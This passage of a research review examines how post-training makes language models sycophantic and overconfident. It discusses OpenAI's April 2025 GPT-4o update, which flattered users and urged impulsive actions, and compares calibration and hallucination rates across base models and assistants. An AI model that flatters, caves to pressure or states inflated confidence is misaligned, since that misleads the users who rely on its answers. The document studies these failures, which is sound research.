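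These experiments show that a correctness-only reward can add overconfidence, and that changing the reward can remove much of it. They also suggest why a company might keep the simpler reward. In Ma and colleagues' tests on the 2024 AIME, the model trained with RLCR got 32.8% of the problems right, compared with 40.0% for the one trained only for correctness. A developer who ranked models by accuracy would choose the overconfident one. The loss isn't always this large, as training with CALIBER lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than two points.

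A calibration reward also depends on the model's starting habits. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics questions from three released models, including Olmo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces, and Wang and colleagues prove that the push toward any confidence value is

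(how often the model states that value) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

A reward has little effect on confidence levels the model rarely states. If stating 30% confidence would earn 0.4 more than the average reward, but the model does so only once in a thousand responses, the push toward stating it is 0.0004. If the model did so half the time, the push would be 0.2. Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which rewards calibrated confidence, lowered its expected calibration error but didn't make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Fine-tuning the model beforehand on examples with a wide range of confidence scores gave better results. The reward alone therefore can't explain the final behavior, although the model's high starting confidence may itself come from earlier post-training.

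### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Accuracy scores don't reward flattery, so the relevant score for sycophancy is user approval. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

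OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

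Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no test required for launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

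That choice is direct evidence that product decisions can determine how much sycophancy users encounter, because OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of approval than to a warning from its own testers. The evidence about training is weaker. The return to the earlier version indicates that something in the update caused the increase, but not which part. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, said each change "may have played a part", and published no results for versions that omitted one of the changes. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

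If only the three named changes mattered, isolating their effects and interactions would take eight versions of the model, one for each combination. Without such a test, nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. The ratings are also a form of human preference, so the episode supports the preference account as well. If the primary reward was restraining sycophancy, the model already had some tendency toward it, and OpenAI didn't identify the source.

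### Differences between companies' models

If companies can choose how often their models guess, their products should differ. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with 6,000 difficult factual questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test, which tells each model to answer only if it is confident. What they call the hallucination rate is

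wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku gave a wrong answer anyway to 26% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was 81%.

Models that know more don't necessarily guess more. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly, close to GPT-5's 39%, and had one of the lowest hallucination rates. xAI's hallucination rate also fell quickly between versions. Jackson and colleagues measured 64% for Grok 4 in 2025, and by April 2026 Artificial Analysis listed a later version, Grok 4.20, at 17%. This drop fits the scoring account, because the test's main ranking subtracts a point for every error, and companies may have trained their models to do well on it. But the two Grok models probably differed in many other ways.

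A model can have a low rate without being reliable. In September 2026 the lowest rate listed by Artificial Analysis was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and a model that always abstained would score 0%. A model with a higher rate can also make fewer errors overall. One that gets 70% of questions right and guesses on 60% of the rest makes errors on 18% of all questions, while one that gets 30% right and guesses on 40% of the rest makes errors on 28%. The more accurate model's rate is also calculated from a different and probably harder set of questions.

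Companies' own figures can be based on other measures and may change. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, and the figure for its predecessor changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it was correcting the post to give its best estimates. These figures shouldn't be compared with the 81% for GPT-5, an older model tested by an outside firm.

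Even on the same test, the gap between 26% and 81% could have several causes. Anthropic and OpenAI use different pretraining data, demonstrations, rewards and reasoning settings, any of which could affect how often a model guesses. Their models may also differ in how well they follow the instruction to answer only when confident. The lower rate could come from penalizing wrong answers during training, or from a base model that is better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't.

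## Whether a base model can be fairly compared with an assistant

Knowing how often each company's base model guesses would help separate these explanations, and all four accounts rely on comparing base models with assistants. But a base model and an assistant usually differ in more than their training. Researchers may give them different prompts and score them on different questions. Many recent base models have also learned from text that older assistants wrote.

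### Giving a base model the assistant's role

A base model has no assistant role until the prompt supplies one. It might follow a user's objection with the user's next sentence or another person's forum post. The result of a comparison can depend on whether researchers give the base model plain text to complete, a few example exchanges, "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, or the chat template of the assistant that developers later made from it.

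The wording of a plain completion prompt can suggest an answer. Yang and colleagues ran SycEval on base models without a chat template, and they ended the prompts that objected to the model's first answer with the label "Revised Answer:". Assistants received the objection as an ordinary chat message without the label. A text that contains this label will probably go on to change the answer, so the prompt may account for part of the base models' high scores of 59% to 78%. This weakens the evidence that SFT reduced sycophancy on that test.

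Few-shot prompts, which begin with example exchanges, also determine which character the model plays. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained the base model of DeepSeek-V3.1 on stories where a helpful character and a contrasting one had opposite habits. When the examples in the prompt showed a helpful, honest assistant, the model took on the helpful character's habit in all five pairs of stories. Examples featuring a dismissive, sarcastic character could reverse this. A base model's sycophancy score could likewise depend on how agreeable the assistant in the examples is.

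Even short role labels can change how a base model responds. Yao and colleagues gave the base model of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, multiple-choice questions with a claim about the answer. In plain text, a claim by the user moved the model's answer more than a claim by a professor, but adding role labels reversed this.

Describing the assistant in the prompt can greatly change how a base model responds. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested whether base models refuse harmful requests. In a follow-up test reported in the comments, Pythia 12B, an older open base model, refused 13% of the requests when the prompt had only role labels, and 100% when it also said that the assistant gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Some of these refusals were statements that the model didn't understand or couldn't help.

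Using the assistant's chat template for both models makes the prompts identical, but the base model may not have learned the markup. The Gemma 2 9B base model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when prompted with Gemma's chat template, so Kissane and colleagues added colons to the template and changed the name of the replying speaker from "model" to "assistant".

Templates made less difference in the study by Yao and colleagues, who ran every model with and without one. The template changed the effect of a claim on a base model's answer by at most 1.3 in log-odds. That is still large enough to matter, because the effects of the strongest and weakest claims on base models differed by only about one or two in log-odds.

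The format can also change which questions a model yields on. Huang and Cai compared each model's question-by-question results under role labels and under the chat template. Among base models, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.01 to 0.89. At the low end, where a model yielded in one format didn't help predict where it would yield in the other. They also asked each checkpoint questions with known answers to test whether it understood the format, and early checkpoints of Olmo 3 failed in the chat template. A low sycophancy score from such a checkpoint might only mean that it couldn't follow the conversation.

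### Missing answers and different questions

Even with a suitable prompt, base models often fail to give an answer that researchers can score. In Yao and colleagues' tests with the chat template, the Mistral 7B base model wrote no answer letter for 9.9% of prompts on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and for 16% in a set of prompts that included negative claims such as "I think the answer is not B". The assistant version omitted the letter for less than 1% of prompts in both cases. The OLMo 2 base model stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message, so Yao and colleagues left it out of their conversation test. Their finding that base models mostly keep their answers when challenged therefore comes from three base models.

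Filtering out incoherent responses can change the size of an effect considerably. On ELEPHANT's advice questions, SFT raised the rate at which Olmo 3 validated the user's feelings by 58 points (from 26% to 84%) if all the base model's responses count, but by 37 points (from 47% to 84%) if only the coherent ones do. If none of the incoherent responses validated the user, the filter must have removed about 45% of responses. Even if all of those would have been validating had the model written them coherently, the base model's rate would be about 71%, still below 84%, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the filter.

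Tests of capitulation usually add another filter by keeping only the questions that a model first answers correctly. An assistant that knows more is then tested on more of the hard questions. Suppose two models both give in on 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. The base model first answers 35 easy and 5 hard questions correctly, and the assistant 35 easy and 20 hard. The base model's capitulation rate is 15% and the assistant's is about 25%, although they respond to pressure in the same way. Real models can differ this much in accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Mistral's base model answered 39% of Yao and colleagues' questions correctly and its assistant 54%.

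One solution is to compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly. Huang and Cai instead wrote the first answers themselves, so every checkpoint started from the same first answer to each question. But a model may give up an answer it didn't produce more readily than one of its own.

Malformed responses can also make a base model look less sycophantic than it is. If a model answers correctly and then writes nonsense after an objection, it has dropped its correct answer, but SycEval doesn't count this as giving in.

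### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

In the forum discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist's essay on the assistant as a character, one reader blamed sycophancy on reinforcement learning and suggested prompting a base model to play a chatbot, to see whether it was less sycophantic than a trained one. But the discussion also raised a problem that better prompts can't solve, which is that a base model trained on text collected since about late 2023 may already have learned sycophancy from ChatGPT's output. Reward training might then add little, and comparing the model before and after it would suggest that rewards weren't responsible, even if they had made ChatGPT sycophantic.

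Suppose that reward training raised an early chatbot's rate of agreement with false claims from 20% to 65%, and that a later base model learned the 65% rate from the chatbot's transcripts. The later model's own reward training would leave the rate at 65% only if the reward favored a moderate amount of agreement. If the reward always favored more agreement, the ideal formula for RLHF predicts that the same incentive would raise the rate from 65% to about 93%. A base model's exposure to chatbot transcripts is a good reason to distrust a comparison that finds no increase, but it doesn't lead to that result under every reward.

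The amount of chatbot text in a base model's training data is usually unknown. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from near zero before 2022. They estimated recent growth at 8.1 percentage points a year, which implies a share of about 11% in January 2025. These figures cover all AI text, including edited business pages, and probably few of the pages counted show a chatbot agreeing with someone. Developers also filter web pages before training. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central ones, so a corpus built mainly from prominent sites would contain less AI text.

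Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1 7B, a base model whose web data all predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It refused about half of 100 harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without having trained on chatbot transcripts. Its refusals were short and blunt, though, while those of two newer base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, often resembled a chatbot's. Removing one direction from the newer models' activations almost eliminated their refusals, but this didn't work on LLaMA 1. Kissane and colleagues caution that LLaMA 1 is also less capable and that newer models differ in other ways. The experiment covered only refusals, so sycophancy and fabrication would need their own tests.

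*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that chatbot text supplies most of a base model's idea of an assistant. Its researchers found a direction associated with the assistant character in the finished versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then added it to the base models. When the base models completed sentences in which the speaker describes itself, the speakers tended to be helpful kinds of people. If chatbot transcripts were the main source, we would expect more of these speakers to be AI systems. The association with being an AI seems to have come mainly from post-training.

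Mid-training can have a more visible effect. Huang and Cai measured how much more likely Olmo 3 7B was to abandon its verdict after a user gave an opposing opinion than after a neutral remark. The difference in probability was 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage and 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, which added instruction data. That data included demonstration answers from the training set of Tülu 3, an older assistant, so the base model may have learned part of this behavior from them.

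The timing doesn't prove that the instruction data caused the rise, since other parts of the data changed too. Adding instruction-style text to pretraining also doesn't always produce the same rise. The pretraining data for the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, also included such text, yet the same measure stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 until supervised fine-tuning.

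### Demonstrations written by other assistants

SFT data can also transfer habits from older assistants to new models. Preference-trained frontier models generated much of the SFT data for the models that Yang and colleagues tested, so a habit that preference rewards created could first appear in them at the SFT stage.

Stage names can obscure some of the training on other models' text. According to Huang and Cai, SFT for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 starts from the reasoning version's SFT checkpoint, not directly from the base model. The step from "base" to "SFT" in Yang and colleagues' results therefore includes both rounds of fine-tuning, including the reasoning answers that other models wrote.

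Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the sycophancy was inherited in this way. In the closest measurement, Blank and colleagues trained Olmo 3 to imitate Qwen3 32B's ordinary answers, which raised Olmo 3's capitulation rate to 21%. Qwen3 32B's own rate was only 13.6%, so the student didn't just copy its teacher's rate. To trace the increase to preference rewards, researchers would also need to train a second student on answers from the same teacher before its preference training.

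### Choosing the baseline

For SmolLM3, the choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion about whether SFT data increased sycophancy. On SycEval, the SFT checkpoint is 12.5 points less sycophantic than the base model, but 28.9 points more sycophantic than the mid-training checkpoint from which SFT began. The second comparison is the relevant one because it measures only what SFT added, while the first also includes the effect of mid-training. The first is also less reliable because the base model's and SFT checkpoint's prompts differed in the "Revised Answer:" label.

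Olmo 3 7B has a similar reversal. The assistant yields less to an opposing opinion than the finished base model does, but more than the model did before mid-training, when it had not yet seen instruction data. By Huang and Cai's measure, the effect of an opposing opinion was 0.24 before mid-training and 0.54 in the finished base model. Post-training the instruction-following version lowered it by no more than about 0.15, to roughly 0.39 or above.

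Such comparisons require published intermediate checkpoints. The leading closed models have no comparable public series, so most of the evidence comes from open models of modest size. Yang and colleagues' models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Yao and colleagues' main tests used models with 7 or 8 billion.

Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. When Yao and colleagues tested larger Qwen2.5 base models in plain text, the user's claim had a larger effect than the professor's at 7 billion parameters, by 0.5 in log-odds. At 72 billion, the professor's claim had the larger effect by the same amount.

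### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Run both models in more than one prompt format, with the same wording, and check whether the difference between them keeps its direction.
- Use easy questions with known answers to confirm that the base model can follow each format.
- Report how many responses were missing or malformed, and compare the models on questions that both could answer.
- Find out whether the pretraining and mid-training data contain chatbot text or instructions, and which models wrote the SFT answers.
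- Measure every available checkpoint, and judge each training stage against the checkpoint from which it started.

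## Whether overconfidence appears only after post-training

Overconfidence is easier to compare across training stages than sycophancy, because a base model can assign probabilities to the options in a multiple-choice exam question without acting as an assistant. The early evidence came from such tests.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions and compared the probability of each answer letter with how often it was right. Their large base models were well calibrated. Models trained with RLHF looked miscalibrated, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected most of this. The adjustment divides the logarithms of all the probabilities by one number, the temperature, then converts the results back into probabilities that sum to one. With two options at 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 gives about 91%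 and 9%.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) made the contrast well known. On part of the exam benchmark MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 for the post-trained one. OpenAI compared only the start and end of post-training, so we can't tell from the result whether demonstrations or rewards raised the error. Both studies' main results also concern answer letters, which a chatbot's users don't see.

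### Why pretraining should produce calibrated probabilities

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model should be calibrated: a miscalibrated one leaves an easy improvement in its training loss. Suppose that, on a large group of questions, a model gives its favorite answer a probability of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The part of its loss that depends on this choice averages

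−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696

If the model lowered the favorite answer to 60% on all these questions and raised the others in proportion, the loss would fall to

−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673

Training should find this adjustment if the network can easily represent it. In their argument about pretraining errors, Kalai and colleagues used a single adjustment to all texts above one probability threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues allow a separate adjustment at each level of confidence. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when none of these adjustments would lower its loss.

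They also extend the argument from single tokens to meanings. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer, so they sample 50 responses to a question and group them by meaning. The share of responses in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

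Adjusting the probability of a meaning is harder than adjusting the probability of a single token. To make answers that mean "Paris" less likely, the network has to change its probabilities from the first token onward, which requires an estimate of how likely its answer is to mean "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network could make the adjustment if such estimates were available. Their assumption that training actually learns such adjustments is plausible, and they support it with weaker theorems and experiments.

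### Three predictions about when calibration fails

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from this argument. Base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Preference optimization and reinforcement learning can break this calibration, because they don't use the prediction loss that the argument depends on. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering, can also break it, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

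They tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered trivia and mathematics questions in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after written reasoning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models weren't better calibrated, so a model can get most questions wrong and still have confidence that matches how often it is right.

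Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. In one series of Mistral 7B models, the base model and the SFT version were both better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was clearly miscalibrated.

Written reasoning also broke the calibration that base models had on mathematics when they answered immediately, but it made them underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different mistakes. Its semantic confidence is 60%, but if most problems go this way, its most common answer is almost always right. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on grade-school problems and overconfident on harder ones.

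A further test supports the proposed mechanism. The researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of that model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. Training the add-on requires no correct answers, since it learns only what the model would say.

### Separating the weights from the chat template

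Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested each assistant on MMLU with and without its chat template to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt format. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities assigned to the answer letters, and the last column gives the share of the total rise in ECE that came with the template.

| Model | Base | Assistant, no template | Assistant, template | Template's share |
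|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 24% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 16% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the new weights added 0.051 to the error and the template added another 0.049. For Qwen3 4B, the weights added 0.197 and the template only 0.002. On average, the weights added 0.131 and the template 0.027, so post-training changed the probabilities even when the prompt looked like the base model's. In the two Llama models, though, the error rose much less, and the template contributed about half of the rise.

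The researchers didn't run the base models with the template, so the results can't show whether the template distorts any model's probabilities or cues behavior learned in post-training. Post-training also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, even though the assistants' probabilities were less well calibrated.

### More confidence in the assistant's own answers

Assistants are also more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's message or in the user's, then asked the assistant how likely it was to be correct. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true", a stated percentage, and a phrase from a scale of "very low" to "very high". Averaged over the six assistants, confidence was higher for the assistant's answer by 16, 18 and 27 percentage points respectively.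 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

The researchers supplied these answers themselves, inserting all four options in turn, including ones that the assistant would have rejected. The bias therefore depends on who appears to have given the answer. Part of the bias may also come from the wording, since the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other.

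Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, because only one can be right. The total averaged 198% to 315%, depending on the measure, when the answers appeared as the assistant's, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Moving an answer to the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without removing it.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues contrast this bias with sycophancy, which would favor the user's answer. But the user's message included an answer with the question and didn't say that the user believed it. An assistant could favor its own answers in this test and still give in to a user who insists. The test also didn't compare assistants with base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training created the bias.

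### Confidence stated in words

Base models are much less well calibrated when researchers ask them to state their confidence. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the six base models had an average ECE of 0.06 for letter probabilities but 0.39 for stated percentages. For the assistants with the template, the figures were 0.22 and 0.61. Post-training made both measures worse, but the base models' stated percentages were already less reliable than the assistants' letter probabilities.

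The argument from training loss gives little reason to expect a pretrained model to state its confidence accurately. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting how confident a writer would claim to be, which reflects the writer's knowledge and needn't match the probability the model assigns to the answer.

Base models can even be underconfident when asked to state their confidence. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability and asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. In eight of the nine pairings of base model and benchmark, the model's average stated confidence was below its accuracy. The Qwen base model answered 85% of the CommonsenseQA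 questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 27%.

Tuning raised the ECE of token probabilities in all nine cases and lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it can fall even when a model becomes overconfident. On the science benchmark ARC-Easy, the base and tuned versions of Llama were both right 82% of the time, but average stated confidence rose from 49% to 90% after tuning. ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.09 because strong underconfidence had become mild overconfidence. The tuned Llama and Mistral models were overconfident on all three benchmarks, whereas their base models were overconfident in only one of six cases, and Qwen remained underconfident after tuning.

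These results seem to conflict with those of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that tuning made stated confidence less accurate in every model. Much of the difference comes from which answers the models were asked to rate. Suppose a base model gives every answer 50% confidence. If researchers ask only about the answers it chose, and 80% of those are right, it is underconfident by 30 points. If they ask about all four options, a quarter of which are right, it is overconfident by 25 points. A tuned model that gives every answer 90% confidence would be better calibrated than the base model on the first test and much worse on the second.

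A larger comparison also found higher calibration error after tuning. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to answer questions from eight classification tasks and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones. However, the prompts differed. Base models were given two worked examples to copy, while tuned models were given only an instruction about the format. The smaller base models often answered 8 or 10 regardless of the question.

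Zhang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was only weakly related to the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135 overall. It averaged 0.118 for base models and 0.172 for tuned ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The familiar finding that base models are calibrated therefore applies much more to their token probabilities than to their stated confidence. A base model's stated confidence may be too low, as Proskurina and colleagues mostly found, or too high, as in the one that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA.

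### Calibration from stage to stage

In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured OLMo 2 7B's confidence on trivia questions at three stages of post-training. The expected calibration error (ECE) depended on how they measured confidence.

| Measure of confidence | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |
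| Stated confidence | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, while the other two measures became more reliable. Whether preference training and RLVR appear to harm or improve calibration therefore depends on the measure. The middle row is the least certain, because the researchers converted a measure of disagreement to a scale from 0 to 1, and the result isn't a true probability.

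The base model's token probabilities were better calibrated than those after any of the three stages. When Tan and colleagues used the base model to score the final assistant's answers, its calibration error was 0.027. If we take that figure as the starting point, SFT accounts for roughly three quarters of the total rise in error. The estimate is rough because the SFT checkpoint wrote different answers from the final assistant's.

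*The Alignment Paradox* reports a similar progression in a Tülu 3 series and a Mistral series, where the probabilities became more concentrated at each stage. In Nakkiran and colleagues' Mistral series, however, the clear change came with DPO.

### Preference collapse

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training causes overconfidence through "preference collapse", in which a model favors one answer much more strongly than people do. Under the ideal formula for RLHF, if raters choose answer A over answer B only 60% of the time, a model that was equally likely to give either answer ends up giving A about 98% of the time when the penalty for moving away from the original model has a strength of 0.1.

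Xiao and colleagues propose that this behavior carries over to multiple-choice exam questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not it is correct. Reward models that give higher scores to confident wording could add to the problem, but a modest preference for any feature is enough to cause collapse if the penalty is weak.

Their experiments also show that the damage can be reversed, but this is weaker evidence about its cause. They fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 exam questions with the correct letters. On other questions from the same benchmarks, the expected calibration error fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.02–0.07, and accuracy rose by one to four points. The error also fell on a benchmark left out of training. But correct labels would probably improve calibration whatever had harmed it. The four models also can't show how common the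 problem is, because the researchers picked ones with notably poor calibration and passed over Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B assistant because it did fairly well in their tests.

### Why fine-tuning can either harm or restore calibration

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods more directly. It reports that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence in Qwen3 4B, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data made calibration worse. The starting model had already been through post-training, so the SFT was extra training on labeled tasks, not the first step from a base model to an assistant.

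That experiment also used unusual DPO pairs. For trivia and grade-school mathematics, the chosen answer was correct and the rejected answer was an empty string. These pairs teach the model to prefer an answer to an empty response, but not how to divide probability between two plausible answers. The result is therefore good evidence about DPO with such pairs, but weaker evidence about DPO on ordinary preference data.

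SFT can also worsen calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports results for base models fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then tested on exam questions in Swahili. ECE rose from 0.192 to 0.402 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.040 to 0.145 for Mistral 7B, but fell slightly for Gemma 2 2B, from 0.077 to 0.069. The models had no preference training, so it can't have caused the increases.

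Nakkiran and colleagues' argument gives reason to expect calibration after both pretraining and SFT, since they use the same kind of loss, but only on new questions like those in the training data. The argument therefore covers a model fine-tuned on exam questions with the correct answer letters and tested on another exam, but not one fine-tuned on English chat demonstrations and tested in Swahili.

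Repeated passes through the data can also lower the training loss without lowering the loss on new questions. Once a model has memorized an answer, further training can reduce the training loss by moving that answer's probability toward 100%, even if this makes the model overconfident elsewhere. Label smoothing counters this by setting the target for each token slightly below 100%. With a smoothing value of 0.1, Llama's error on the Swahili test was 0.125, lower than the base model's. Xiao and colleagues found a related limit when they also trained their Tülu 3 model to predict the text of the questions. Its accuracy rose to 83%, but its error was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after the lighter fine-tuning.

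Differences in measurement account for some of the remaining conflict. Tan and colleagues averaged the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, so their measure depends on how the answer is worded. If a two-token name has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.70. If the model puts the name in a sentence with six predictable tokens at 0.98 each, the average rises to 0.91, though the model is no surer of the name. Grouping answers by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

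The effect of post-training on confidence also depends on the task. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how well confidence separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance. SFT raised the score for average token probability from 0.09 to 0.37 on translation into Afrikaans and from 0.06 to 0.35 on reading questions, but made almost no difference on mathematics. In reasoning models, the effect also depends on when researchers measure confidence. According to *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), confidence after SFT was most useful for deciding when to stop reasoning early, while confidence after reinforcement learning was best for choosing among finished attempts.

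### How much of the base model's calibration survives

Post-training seems to distort the information behind calibrated probabilities more than destroy it. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the assistant's final internal activations to the base model's, without using correct answers, and then computed confidence with the base model's output layer. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, this lowered the expected calibration error from 0.173 to 0.039.

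A temperature chosen using the correct answers gave a slightly lower error, 0.023. Changing the temperature can't change which option a model ranks first, so much of the problem on these questions was that the probabilities were too extreme overall. But when Tan and colleagues chose the temperature on one dataset and used it on another, the error was 0.089 higher on average than when they used the same dataset for both.

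Other work suggests that overconfidence can come from changes late in the network or from the overall strength of post-training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which final confidence rises while the network's intermediate decisions stay largely the same. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) recovered much of the lost calibration by blending a model's weights from before and after alignment.

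The base model's probabilities are an imperfect standard, however. When Tan and colleagues used them to score the Llama assistant's answers to SQuAD questions, a harder test for this model, the error was 0.296, much better than the assistant's own 0.526 but still poor. A base model may be calibrated on its own answers and still give too much probability to another model's answers.

### Whether training for agreement harms calibration

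Training a model to agree could make it overconfident even if no reward favored confidence. SFT calibrates a model to the answers in its demonstrations, which may be wrong. Suppose 95% of the demonstrations give the user's suggested answer, and the model learns to assign that answer a probability of 95%. The model is then overconfident by 5 points if users are right 90% of the time, and by 45 points if they are right half the time.

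This kind of harm should appear mainly when the prompt contains a suggestion. Preference collapse could make probabilities too extreme on other prompts as well, whether or not the chosen answers in training agreed with the user. Researchers could distinguish the two by training one copy of a model to prefer agreement and another to prefer correction, using the same pairs with the labels reversed, and then measuring calibration with and without a user's suggestion. If both copies became equally overconfident on questions without a suggestion, the cause would be preference training itself rather than the reward for agreement.

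## Whether base models already agree with users

Researchers disagree more about sycophancy in base models than about their calibration. Since 2022, some have reported that base models agree with users about as much as assistants do, others that they agree more, and others that they hardly agree at all. Some of these studies measured deference, some measured capitulation, and some mixed the two.

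### The opinion tests of 2022 and 2023

The dispute began in 2022, when Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published an opinion test with questions about politics, philosophy and language-processing research. They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters after different amounts of RLHF, including none. The large models strongly favored the answer that matched the user's view, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Perez and colleagues thought online discussions between like-minded people in the pretraining text could explain this.

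The result looked like a failure of calibration to nostalgebraist, who wrote *the void*, because a base model has little evidence that a character labeled "Assistant" shares the user's opinions and so should give both answers a substantial probability. In 2023 nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models. Yao and colleagues report that these models showed little or no sycophancy and that only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. The base model davinci sided with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% is neutral.

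Readers suggested several reasons for the difference, including the scoring method and the prompt. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the matching answer, while Perez and colleagues had counted how often that answer was the more probable one. A model that gives the matching answer a probability of 55% on every question scores 55% by the first method and 100% by the second, but switching to the second method barely changed nostalgebraist's results. The prompt in the original test ended with "I believe the best answer is". Adding those words raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered the score of davinci-002, a newer base model, from 53.5% to 52.6%.

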